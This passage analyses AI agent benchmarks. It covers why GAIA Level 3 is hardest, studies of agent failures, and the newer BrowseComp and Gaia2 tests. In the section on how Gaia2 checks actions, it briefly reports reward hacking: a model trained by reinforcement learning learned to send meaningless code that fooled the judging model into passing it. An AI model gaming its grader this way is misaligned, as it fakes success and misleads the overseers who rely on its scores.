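GAIA defines its levels with only rough ranges for the number of steps, so the calculations here assume 5 steps at Level 1, 8 at Level 2 and 15 at Level 3. That makes Level 2 questions 1.6 times as long as Level 1 questions, and Level 3 questions three times as long. The annotator times that Mialon and colleagues recorded give similar ratios of 1.5 and 2.6.

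This table shows how the scores would change if a system's error rate kept halving:

| Errors per 100 steps | Level 1, % | Level 2, % | Level 3, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| 12 | 53 | 36 | 15 |
| 6 | 73 | 61 | 40 |
| 3 | 86 | 78 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 93 | 89 | 80 |

The first halving adds about 27 points at Level 1 but only 13 at Level 3. The second adds 21 points at Level 1 and 25 at Level 3. Level 3 scores therefore stay near zero while scores on short questions are already rising quickly, and most of the Level 3 gain comes later. This would happen even if no single step at Level 3 were harder than a step at Level 1.

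The formula also predicts the scores at Levels 2 and 3 by raising the Level 1 score to the power of 1.6 for Level 2 and cubing it for Level 3. GPT-4 with plugins scored 0.303 at Level 1, so its predicted scores are 0.15 at Level 2 and 0.03 at Level 3.

| System | Level 1, actual % | Level 2, predicted | Level 2, actual | Level 3, predicted | Level 3, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with plugins, Nov 2023 | 30.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 0 |
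| Sibyl, July 2024 | 47.3 | 30.2 | 32.7 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| Omne, Oct 2024 | 53.8 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 15.6 | 26.5 |
| Langfun, Dec 2024 | 58.1 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 19.6 | 25.0 |
| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 87.8 |
| People | 93.9 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 82.8 | 87.3 |

The predictions are roughly right for such a simple rule. GPT-4's score of zero at Level 3 is unsurprising, because a system with a 2.8% chance of answering each of 75 questions correctly would get them all wrong about one time in eight.

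### What the gap in 2026 suggests

Given the Level 1 score of CustomGPT.ai's agent, the formula predicts that it would get about five Level 2 questions and three Level 3 questions wrong. The scores Hugging Face lists correspond to 13 and 6. If Level 1 questions take five steps, Level 2 questions would have to take about 20 and Level 3 questions about 30 for the formula to give those scores. But Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps by definition, so the number of steps probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

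The simplest explanation is that the agent was lucky at Level 1, where it got only two questions wrong. If it had gotten four or five wrong, the predictions for the other levels would have been about right. Individual steps may also be harder at Levels 2 and 3, and faulty answer keys could add failures unrelated to the agent.

Fitting one error rate to all three levels relies less on Level 1. With a fatal error on 0.9% of steps, we would expect about 4, 11 and 6 wrong answers at Levels 1, 2 and 3. The actual numbers were 2, 13 and 6, and chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about half the time. GPT-4's 2023 results also fit a single rate fairly well. At a rate of about 24%, we would expect 38, 29 and 1 right answers, and GPT-4 got 44, 24 and 0.

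If this reading is right, fatal errors fell from about one in every four steps to about one in every 110, and the 2026 scores are no evidence of a special obstacle at Level 3.

### Where the formula is too simple

The agents of 2024 did better at Level 3 than the formula predicts, which can happen when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a system solves 90% of one half of the Level 1 questions and 10% of the other half. Its Level 1 score is 50%, so the formula predicts 12.5% on questions three times as long. But if the longer questions divide in the same way, the system will solve 73% of one half and almost none of the other, for a score of about 36%. Real questions certainly vary in difficulty, so a score below the prediction probably means that the steps are harder at the higher levels or that the system was unlucky.

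The annotators' step counts only loosely measure the work a question takes. *OWL* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the annotators' notes for three Level 3 questions that its agent failed. The notes list 7, 17 and 20 steps. The seven-step question requires matching each table in a spreadsheet to the paper it came from, among those cited in an article on chocolate. Searching for all of the article's references, of which there are at least 29, counts as one step.

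The number of steps an agent takes can also differ. In two GAIA runs described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Magentic-One's agents exchanged 71 and 90 messages before answering. An agent that needs 90 messages will usually fail if each message has even a few per cent chance of containing a fatal error.

Agents also recover from many errors. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with software debugging experience label every error in a set of agent runs. The GAIA runs came from Open Deep Research, using OpenAI's o3-mini, on text-only questions. The annotators marked 579 errors in 118 runs, nearly five per run, and all but a few runs had at least one. Open Deep Research often answers GAIA questions correctly, so some of the runs with errors probably still ended in the right answer.

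*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives the annotators' impact ratings for 570 of the GAIA errors: 270 were high, 180 medium and 120 low. On average, each run had more than two high-impact errors.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a **decisive error** as an error that, if corrected, would have turned a failed run into a success, provided that the agents also acted correctly afterwards. If a run has several, the paper counts the earliest. The *p* in the formula is therefore best understood as the chance that an agent completes a step without making an error it fails to repair. Its rise since 2023 could come from fewer mistakes, better recovery or both.

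The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), decisive errors in Magentic-One's runs fell mostly in the early steps, when its Orchestrator plans the work. An assistant may therefore fail a long question because it is harder to plan, even if carrying out the plan adds little risk. Scores by level can't separate the effect of harder planning from the effect of more steps, because both make long questions harder.

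### Whether images, video and websites explain the gap

More than half of GAIA's Level 3 validation questions depend on something other than ordinary text, compared with about a quarter of those at Level 1. If agents are bad with images, recordings and video, this alone could lower their Level 3 scores.

The levels rank in the same order without those questions, however. The formula predicts 37% at Level 2 and 16% at Level 3 from Search-o1-32B's Level 1 score on the text-only subset. The actual scores were 34.6% and 16.7%, so the number of steps alone could explain this agent's results. But this is only one agent, and it answered only two Level 3 questions correctly.

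Hu, Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence on causes because they classified 52 failures by level. In their system, a planner splits each question into tasks, and a coordinator assigns these to three workers: one for the web, one for documents and media, and one for reasoning and code. The table groups some of their categories.

| Main cause of failure in *OWL* | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
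|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous plan | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Too much text for the model's context | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tool failed on an image, audio or video | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Web or document tool failed | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Model could not write working code | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Ambiguous question | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Invented facts, faulty final reasoning or wrong format | 0 | 4 | 1 |
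| Total | 8 | 28 | 16 |

Poor planning, the wrong choice of tool or missing context caused 12 of the 16 failures at Level 3, but only 7 of the 36 at Levels 1 and 2. The tools themselves failed in one case at Level 3 and in 16 at Levels 1 and 2. If tool failures were unrelated to level, the chance of seeing so few at Level 3 would be less than 1%.

If these were all the system's failures on the validation set, then problems with planning, tool choice or context caused it to fail on about 4% of Level 1 questions, 6% of Level 2 and 46% of Level 3. If the risk of such a failure were the same at every step, the Level 3 rate would be only about three times the Level 1 rate. Long questions therefore seem to have been harder for this system to organise, as well as longer to carry out.

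Each failure has only one label, so some problems with images and video may go uncounted. For example, a run that fails because of a bad plan may never reach a file that the tool could not have read.

One Level 3 question shows how the causes overlap. The task was to find the airflow of two computer fans, the "Cheater" and the "Cheater Beater", as measured in the fourth season of a YouTube series. The figures appear in an on-screen table about eight minutes into a video. The annotator searched for the figures as text, found nothing, and watched the video. The agent searched for one episode after another but never opened a video. Hu, Zhou and colleagues classified the failure as a wrong choice of tool, though the question would have been much easier if the figures had been on an ordinary web page.

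Fourney and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed agents from Magentic-One. The file-reading agent mattered most at Level 2, where many questions come with an attachment, and the web agent mattered most at Level 1. Mialon and colleagues also found that people took longer on questions with more steps, but the time they needed was less clearly related to the number of tools. A question that uses many kinds of evidence is therefore not necessarily a long one.

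### What other failure studies add

Several other groups have labelled failed runs, but their published totals don't separate Level 3 from the other levels. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from GAIA and AssistantBench. In the Magentic-One runs, the web agent made the decisive error more often than any other agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, whose sample also covers software work, attributes about half of all failures to agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on their surroundings.

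These results show that websites cause trouble, but not that they cause more at Level 3. In Hu, Zhou and colleagues' sample, all seven failures of the web tool came at Levels 1 and 2. Agents that browse may also take more steps than those that don't, which would give them more chances to make the decisive error.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues classified failures in more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The collection includes Magentic-One's runs on GAIA, but the overall percentages combine them with other frameworks and tasks, so they are of little use for comparing GAIA's levels.

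All these labels involve judgement. A run can contain mistakes by several agents, and choosing the one that mattered most is partly subjective. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts spend a total of 84 hours labelling the study's 184 failures. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

Language models are much worse than people at diagnosing failed runs. The best automatic method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. When Deshpande and colleagues asked models to find each error in a run and name its type, the best model got both right for 18% of the GAIA errors. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o write a post-mortem for each Magentic-One run and label the causes, which let them cover far more runs than people could read. Because models did so poorly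 in the other two studies, these labels are weaker evidence than labels from people.

### Whether Level 3 questions are more ambiguous

Level 3 questions were harder to write. In Mialon and colleagues' checks, 75% of Level 1 drafts passed as written, compared with 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3. Some flaws may have survived the later repairs, and questions that needed more repairs may have been more likely to keep one.

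An unambiguous draft could still fail if the writer or the checkers made a mistake. By a rough estimate, mistakes alone would have caused about 6% of Level 1 drafts and 14% of Level 3 drafts to fail. This assumes that writers and checkers made errors at the rates in the human scores, and that a draft failed if the writer or both checkers were wrong. The actual failure rates were 25% and 53%, so most failures probably came from the wording or the sources.

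Human scores drop less from Level 1 to Level 3 than the multiplying-errors formula predicts, so ordinary slips on longer questions could cause the entire drop, even without ambiguity.

Some questions also depend on an everyday reading that a system might miss by taking the words too literally. Mialon and colleagues accepted this because they wanted AI systems to understand questions as people do. In one Level 3 question, someone travels in the wrong direction on the Washington metro and asks how many stations they are from their original destination. The answer key lists 8, which counts the destination but not the starting point.

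Hu, Zhou and colleagues' planner changed the question slightly, to how many stations lay *between* the two. The agent found the right stations and correctly identified them as numbers 9 and 17 on the right line, which are eight stops apart. It then counted the seven stations in between and answered 7. The researchers blamed the planner's wording.

They attributed only five of the 52 failures to ambiguous questions: one at Level 1, two at Level 2 and two at Level 3. Removing all five would not have changed the order of the levels. So ambiguity was at most a small part of why Level 3 was harder for this system in 2025.

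Ambiguity may matter more for the best agents of 2026, because they no longer make most of the other errors. If ambiguity caused failures on the hidden test set at the same rate as in this sample, it would account for about four of CustomGPT.ai's six wrong answers at Level 3, about four of its 13 at Level 2 and both of its wrong answers at Level 1. This estimate relies on only five labelled failures, and a better agent might guess the intended meaning more often.

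### How much could be chance

Level 3 is the smallest level, so its scores are the least precise. The **standard error** is the typical amount by which a score would vary if GAIA's creators had drawn a different set of questions of the same kind. For a score *s* on *n* questions, it is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

| Set and level | Questions | One question is worth | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 90% |
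|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, Level 1 | 93 | 1.1 points | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Test, Level 2 | 159 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Test, Level 3 | 49 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Validation, Level 1 | 53 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Validation, Level 2 | 86 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Validation, Level 3 | 26 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 5.9 |

In June 2026, CustomGPT.ai's agent scored four points lower at Level 3 than at Level 2. The standard error of that difference is about five points, so the two levels could be equally hard for it. The ten-point gap between Levels 1 and 3 is stronger evidence that Level 3 was harder, because chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50 if the two levels were equally hard.

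Level 3 has only 49 test questions, so its scores are less certain, but a small sample doesn't by itself lower them. Those 49 questions could happen to be unusually hard for Level 3, which would lower every agent's score. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because agents also tend to score lowest on the 26 separate Level 3 questions in the validation set.

### Runs that break the usual order

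Level 3 is not the hardest level in every run. Of the 23 runs on HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page, two scored higher at Level 3 than at Level 2, and a third scored higher at Level 2 than at Level 1. All three used the HAL Generalist Agent scaffold.

| Model | Level 1, % | Level 2, % | Level 3, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Low | 71.7 | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 34.0 | 27.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8 | 55.8 | 23.1 |

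Each of the two exceptions at Level 3 would have disappeared with one fewer correct answer. o4-mini Low answered 14 of the 26 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered eight. In the Open Deep Research scaffold, both models scored lower at Level 3 than at Level 2, by 21 and 15 points respectively. Chance alone would likely produce some reversals across HAL's 23 runs.

Even so, agents with similar totals can have very different strengths. In the Generalist Agent, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 51% of Level 1 questions and none at Level 3, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 34% at Level 1 and 31% at Level 3. The formula predicts about 13% at Level 3 for DeepSeek V3 and 4% for Claude Opus 4, so it can be badly wrong about a single run.

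Mialon and colleagues noted that GPT-4 and other assistants struggled with puzzles, many of which are at Level 1. The difficulty of these puzzles has little to do with length or tools. In the Rubik's cube puzzle, one piece with two colours is missing, and the task is to name it using clues about which pieces have been found.

A Rubik's cube has 12 pieces with two colours. The clues rule out the four with blue, three more with orange and three more with red. That leaves green-yellow and green-white, and another clue rules out green-yellow, so the answer is green and white. GPT-4 listed most of the clues correctly but then answered red and yellow, a piece the clues had ruled out.

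Models trained to reason at length seem to have helped most at Level 1. When Fourney and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview for Magentic-One's Coder and Orchestrator, the score rose by nearly nine points at Level 1 and by about four at each of the other levels. They suggested that scores rose more on GAIA than on their other benchmarks because GAIA has more logical puzzles. In the HAL Generalist Agent, the reasoning model o4-mini Low answered ten more Level 1 questions correctly than GPT-4.1, but four fewer at Level 2. The two models tied at Level 1 in Open Deep Research, so the advantage depended on the scaffold.

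### Which questions still fail in 2026

The leaderboard gives only a score for each level, so nobody outside Hugging Face can tell which test questions the best agents still get wrong. Level 2 has more than half of the questions, which is the main reason it accounts for 13 of CustomGPT.ai's 21 wrong answers and for 6 of AgentOrchestra's 11 on the validation set. Level 3 still has the highest failure rate, about 12% for both agents.

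The most recent evidence on causes comes from *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an August study of systems that divide up a question and also run copies of an agent side by side. It classifies 104 failures from all three levels:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or calculation, despite having the relevant information | 64 | 62% |
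| Failure to find, extract or check evidence on websites, in files or in media | 24 | 23% |
| An early mistake that spread to later steps | 11 | 11% |
| Parallel runs that duplicated each other's work | 5 | 5% |

Using evidence correctly was a bigger problem for these systems than finding it. In 2025, Hu, Zhou and colleagues had attributed 17 of their 52 failures to limited tools, more than to any other broad cause. Tools may have improved since then, but the two studies used different systems and categories, so they can't show a trend.

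The formula can hold even though only 11 failures came from spreading mistakes, because it doesn't require one mistake to cause another. A single unrepaired mistake anywhere in the run is enough, so the 64 reasoning errors and many of the 24 failures with evidence fit the formula equally well. A long question gives an agent more calculations to get wrong and more pages to misread.

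## Harder tests of the same kind: BrowseComp and Gaia2

As GAIA scores neared their ceiling, two newer tests made different parts of an assistant's job harder. In OpenAI's BrowseComp, from April 2025, each answer is still one short fact, but it is very hard to find. In Meta's Gaia2, from September 2025, an agent acts for a user on a simulated phone, where messages keep arriving and deadlines pass while the agent works. The best BrowseComp scores reached 90% in about a year, less than half the time GAIA took. Published Gaia2 scores are much lower, and a design that helps an agent on GAIA can hurt it on Gaia2.

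### Writing a question backwards from its answer

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper about a later search test, annotators started with a fact they already knew and added conditions until only that fact met them all. Each question then had to pass three checks:

- Up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer.
- Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and OpenAI's deep research, failed to find it.
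- Another person could not find it within ten minutes. If someone did, the annotator added more conditions.

One published example, which Steel's tracker reproduces, asks which teams played in a football match between 1990 and 1994. The referee was Brazilian, each side received two yellow cards, and one of the four substitutions was for an injury in the first 25 minutes. A single match report is enough to confirm the answer, but finding it means searching through reports from five years of matches with Brazilian referees.

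GAIA questions often name a starting point, such as NASA's picture for a particular date, and are hard because the assistant must complete every step from there. BrowseComp questions describe the answer without indicating where to look. They also have none of the photographs and spreadsheets that come with some GAIA questions, so nearly all the difficulty is in the search.

An annotator who writes a question backwards from its answer knows that the answer meets every condition but can't easily prove that no other answer does. A system that found another valid answer would get no credit for it.

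### Hard for people, but partly answerable from memory

BrowseComp is hard for people as well as for AI agents, whereas GAIA's creators chose questions that people find easy. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that people using only web search solved 30% of a sample of BrowseComp questions, even though they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. On GAIA, people scored 92%, usually taking under 20 minutes per question. A high GAIA score therefore shows only that an agent has caught up with people, while a high BrowseComp score shows that it searches better than patient people do.

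The researchers also measured what share of BrowseComp questions models could answer without searching, allowing four attempts per question (pass@4). MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, solved 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them. The two models were about three points apart with tools, but DeepSeek's score depended much more on searching.

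In another experiment, the researchers replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models had averaged 26.1% on these questions without tools. When they searched this collection, they averaged 6.2%, because searching led them to abandon correct answers they could have given from memory.

The researchers concluded that agents mostly use search to confirm their own guesses. More than half of the agents' queries contained a key idea that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

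The missing-evidence experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the remaining collection included documents chosen to mislead, and dropping a guess after finding no support for it can be sensible. Guessing first and checking afterwards is also a reasonable way to search, and experts do it. But it means a BrowseComp score combines what a model already knows with how well it can find information.

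### One year from launch to 90%

The table shows some of the highest BrowseComp scores on Steel's tracker, which takes them mainly from developers' own reports.

| Model | Released | BrowseComp, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 77.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents in parallel | By July 2026 | 92.2 |
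| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | By July 2026 | 93.3 |

The record has probably risen since then, because OpenAI's September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes the model as state of the art on browsing.

BrowseComp scores reached 90% about 12 months after the test's launch, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026. GAIA scores took about 26 months, counting to Lemon Agent's 91.4% in February 2026, the first dated score above 90% on GAIA's test set. The two tests therefore reached 90% within three months of each other. Steel listed GAIA's best score as 92.4% one week before GPT-5.5 Pro's release.

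This suggests that the same advances raised both scores. The leading agents could barely browse when GAIA launched, but developers were already training models to search by the time BrowseComp came out. One system, MiroThinker-H1, scored 88.2% on BrowseComp and 88.5% on GAIA. The comparison of pace is rough because Hugging Face grades GAIA's hidden test answers, while developers report their own BrowseComp scores and choose their own settings.

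Those settings affect scores a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% as a single agent and two points more with four agents in parallel. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and five points more with several agents. Many developers also use context management to make room for longer searches, which raised the open-weight model GLM-4.7's score from 52.0% to 67.5%.

### What happens when the facts are new

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 similar questions to reduce the help that models get from memory. Each depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, from sources such as sports results, earthquake records and reports of software flaws. The questions exclude widely reported events, which models can pick up quickly through further training. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%.

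They ran 11 models in one simple scaffold without context management. The table compares the scores five of these models got in that setup with the scores the tracker takes from developers' reports.

| Model | BrowseComp, developer's setup, % | BrowseComp, shared scaffold, % | LiveBrowseComp, shared scaffold, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 67.0 | 40.0 |
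| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.4 | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 76.3 | 60.4 | 28.0 |

Without their developers' own setups, these five models scored 11 to 24 points lower. On questions about new facts, their scores fell another 23 to 32 points. Across all 11 models, the average drop on the new questions was 29 points. DeepSeek V3.2 had the smallest drop, 14 points. It had the lowest BrowseComp score but did better than five other models on the new questions.

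People solved 31% of the new questions, almost the same share as on BrowseComp, so the questions don't seem to be harder to search for. A plausible explanation for most of the drop is that the models could no longer rely on memory. The lower scores are probably the better guide for a user who wants to know about something that happened last month. The questions will gradually lose this advantage as developers train new models on text from 2026.

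### A phone that keeps changing

In GAIA and BrowseComp, the question stays the same however long the agent thinks, and only the final answer counts. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), a post published with Gaia2, calls GAIA "read-only" because the agent looks things up but changes nothing. In Gaia2, the agent also sends messages, edits calendars and orders cabs.

Gaia2 tests assistants on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Each phone belongs to an invented person and holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of contacts, emails and other records, often more than a model can read at once. The simulator, which Meta described in *ARE* (2025), has a clock that keeps running while the model writes, so a friend may reply or a deadline may pass before a slow model acts.

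Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, divide the test into seven abilities:

- **Execution:** make a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under.
- **Search:** combine facts from several apps, such as which city most of the user's friends live in.
- **Ambiguity:** notice that a request is impossible or unclear and tell the user, for example when a daily yoga session clashes with other events.
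- **Adaptability:** change the plan when something happens, such as a friend asking to view a different flat.
- **Time:** act at the right moment, such as ordering a cab if colleagues haven't replied after three minutes.
- **Noise:** cope with tools that fail at random and with irrelevant messages.
- **Agent2Agent:** get things done by messaging other agents that control the apps.

People wrote 800 scenarios for the first five abilities, 160 for each. Another 320 scenarios adapt some of these for the last two.

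One of Froger and colleagues' examples has two parts:

1. The user tells the agent to ask their mother for the family's streaming password.
2. The agent sends the mother a message in the Chats app and tells the user.
3. The simulator pauses and checks what the agent has done so far.
4. The user then tells the agent to pass the password on to their father as soon as it arrives.
5. The agent looks for a reply in Chats, where it sent the request.
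6. The mother replies by email instead, and the simulator adds a notification to the agent's context.
7. The agent stops searching Chats, opens the email, sends the password to the father and reports back.
8. The simulator checks the whole exchange.

No step here is difficult for a person, but the agent has to notice that the information has arrived somewhere unexpected and stop what it was doing, which no GAIA question requires.

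### How Gaia2 checks actions

For each scenario, annotators recorded the smallest set of changes that completes the task. A checking program compares these with the changes the agent made. The program ignores searching and reading, so the agent can do any amount of either.

The agent must use the same tools as the annotator, the same number of times. Some details, such as which email it replies to, must match exactly. A language model judges details that can vary, such as the wording of a message. The order of actions matters only when one depends on another. For example, the agent can't forward the password before it has the email.

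For timed actions, the program accepts anything from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late. If the agent is supposed to order the cab after three minutes, it must do so between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds.

Froger and colleagues compared the program's judgements with people's on 450 runs. Of the runs the program passed, 99% had succeeded, and it passed 95% of the successful runs. When a language model did all the judging, only 53% of the runs it passed had succeeded.

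The program can be too strict. It fails an agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it, because the correction adds an extra action. It also fails an agent that sends the right text through the Messages app when the annotator used Chats. An early version could also be too lenient. When the researchers used it to train a model by reinforcement learning, the model learned to send messages full of meaningless code that led the judging model to pass them by mistake. The researchers fixed this by adding a check on style.

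### Scores by ability, 2025 and 2026

When Gaia2 launched, GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%. It still led Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026, but this is weak evidence about progress because all the entries were Meta's own runs from September 2025.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* provides more recent results, from October 2026, on four of the seven abilities, using 128 scenarios, 32 for each. The researchers' own system, POrchestra, has a lead agent that gives tasks to other agents. Those agents can pause at any point, explain what has gone wrong and ask for a new goal or different tools, whereas agents in many such systems keep the same instructions and tools until they finish. When the researchers removed a tool mid-run, 92% of runs recovered.

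| Ability, % | GPT-5 High, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, 2025 | POrchestra with Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | POrchestra with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 69.2 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| Search | 79.6 | 60.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| Adaptability | 40.4 | 42.1 | 31.3 | 46.9 |
| Time | 0.0 | 8.5 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| Average of these four | 47.3 | 43.3 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| Ambiguity | 51.9 | 27.3 | – | – |
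| Noise | 35.4 | 31.2 | – | – |
| Agent2Agent | 17.9 | 32.5 | – | – |
| Average of all seven | 42.1 | 37.8 | – | – |

On the four abilities that both groups tested, the best average rose by about eight points in a year. POrchestra with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the higher average, beat GPT-5 by the most on Time and by several points each on Search and Adaptability. Execution scores were lower in 2026, probably because the newer models are small and fast. With only 32 scenarios per ability, each scenario is worth three points, and differences of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance.

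Among the abilities with recent scores, assistants score lowest on Adaptability and Time. Agent2Agent scores were also low in 2025, and Froger and colleagues found that they depend on every agent involved. When Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, played both the main agent and the agents controlling the apps, it completed 8.5% of the scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 29.3% in both roles, and mixed teams scored between the two.

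None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, so the highest score current systems could reach on Gaia2 is unknown.

### Whether more reasoning still means missed deadlines

Froger and colleagues concluded that stronger reasoning often came at the cost of acting on time. GPT-5 shows this clearly because they tested it at three settings:

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution, % | Search, % | Time, % |
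|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 79.6 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 High's score on the Time scenarios rose from 0% to 34.4% when the clock paused while the model was thinking. Slowness therefore explains its failures on about a third of these scenarios. The model still failed the other two-thirds, so faster reasoning alone would not have solved them.

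The trade-off did not always hold, even in 2025. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer raised its Execution score by four points and barely changed its Time score, which was 8.5% with longer reasoning and 8.1% without. The reasoning version wrote more at each step but took fewer steps.

Newer models have weakened the trade-off further. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* reports that three of them scored 22% to 28% on Time in a plain ReAct loop similar to the one Froger and colleagues used. In 2025, no model had scored above 8.5%. But the three newer models scored only 34% to 50% on Execution, so these results don't show that one model can be excellent at both.

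OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, gives better evidence that speed and ability can improve together. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Even 40 minutes is much longer than Gaia2's Time scenarios, which last at most five. A given model still takes longer when it reasons more, and no published Gaia2 result shows whether the best current models can tell when to reason less.

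### What the newer tests suggest about GAIA scores

| | GAIA | BrowseComp | Gaia2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main difficulty | Completing many steps without a fatal error | Finding a place to start | Acting correctly as things change |
| Setting | Live web and attached files | Live web | Simulated phone |
| What counts | A short answer | A short answer | Every change the agent makes |
| How people do | 92% | 30% in *LiveBrowseComp* | Annotators can solve every task |
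| First dated score of at least 90% | February 2026 | April 2026 | None |

BrowseComp grades answers the way GAIA does and also relies on the web, but it doesn't require questions to be easy for people. Gaia2 still aims for questions that people find easy, though it changes almost everything else about GAIA. Some GAIA questions no longer work because the web pages they depend on have changed or disappeared. Gaia2 avoids this problem by using a simulated phone, whose pages nobody outside the test can change or delete.

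BrowseComp scores rose rapidly on questions that defeat most people, which supports reading GAIA scores as evidence of real skill at finding information. But some of the rise in GAIA scores may come from what models already know. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested six models on GAIA without tools, and each solved at least 20% of the questions in four attempts. GPT-4 solved 4% in 2023, with one attempt. Some GAIA questions are puzzles that need no tools, and some answers may have leaked, so these scores don't measure general knowledge alone.

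Gaia2 results suggest that GAIA measures only part of the robustness its creators were interested in. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* tested eight agent designs, each with three models, on both benchmarks. Across the 24 combinations, the correlation between GAIA and Gaia2 scores is about 0.67, so differences in GAIA scores account for a little under half of the variation in Gaia2 scores.

A scaffold can even help on one test and hurt on the other. With Gemini 3 Flash, switching from a plain ReAct loop to AOrchestra, which creates a new agent for each part of a task, raised the GAIA score from 69.1% to 76.4% but lowered the Gaia2 score from 46.9% to 39.8%. AutoAgents fixes its team and plan before starting. It scored between 47% and 68% with the three models on GAIA, where the question stays the same. With all three, it failed every Gaia2 Adaptability scenario, because a fixed plan fails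 when a reply changes what the user needs.
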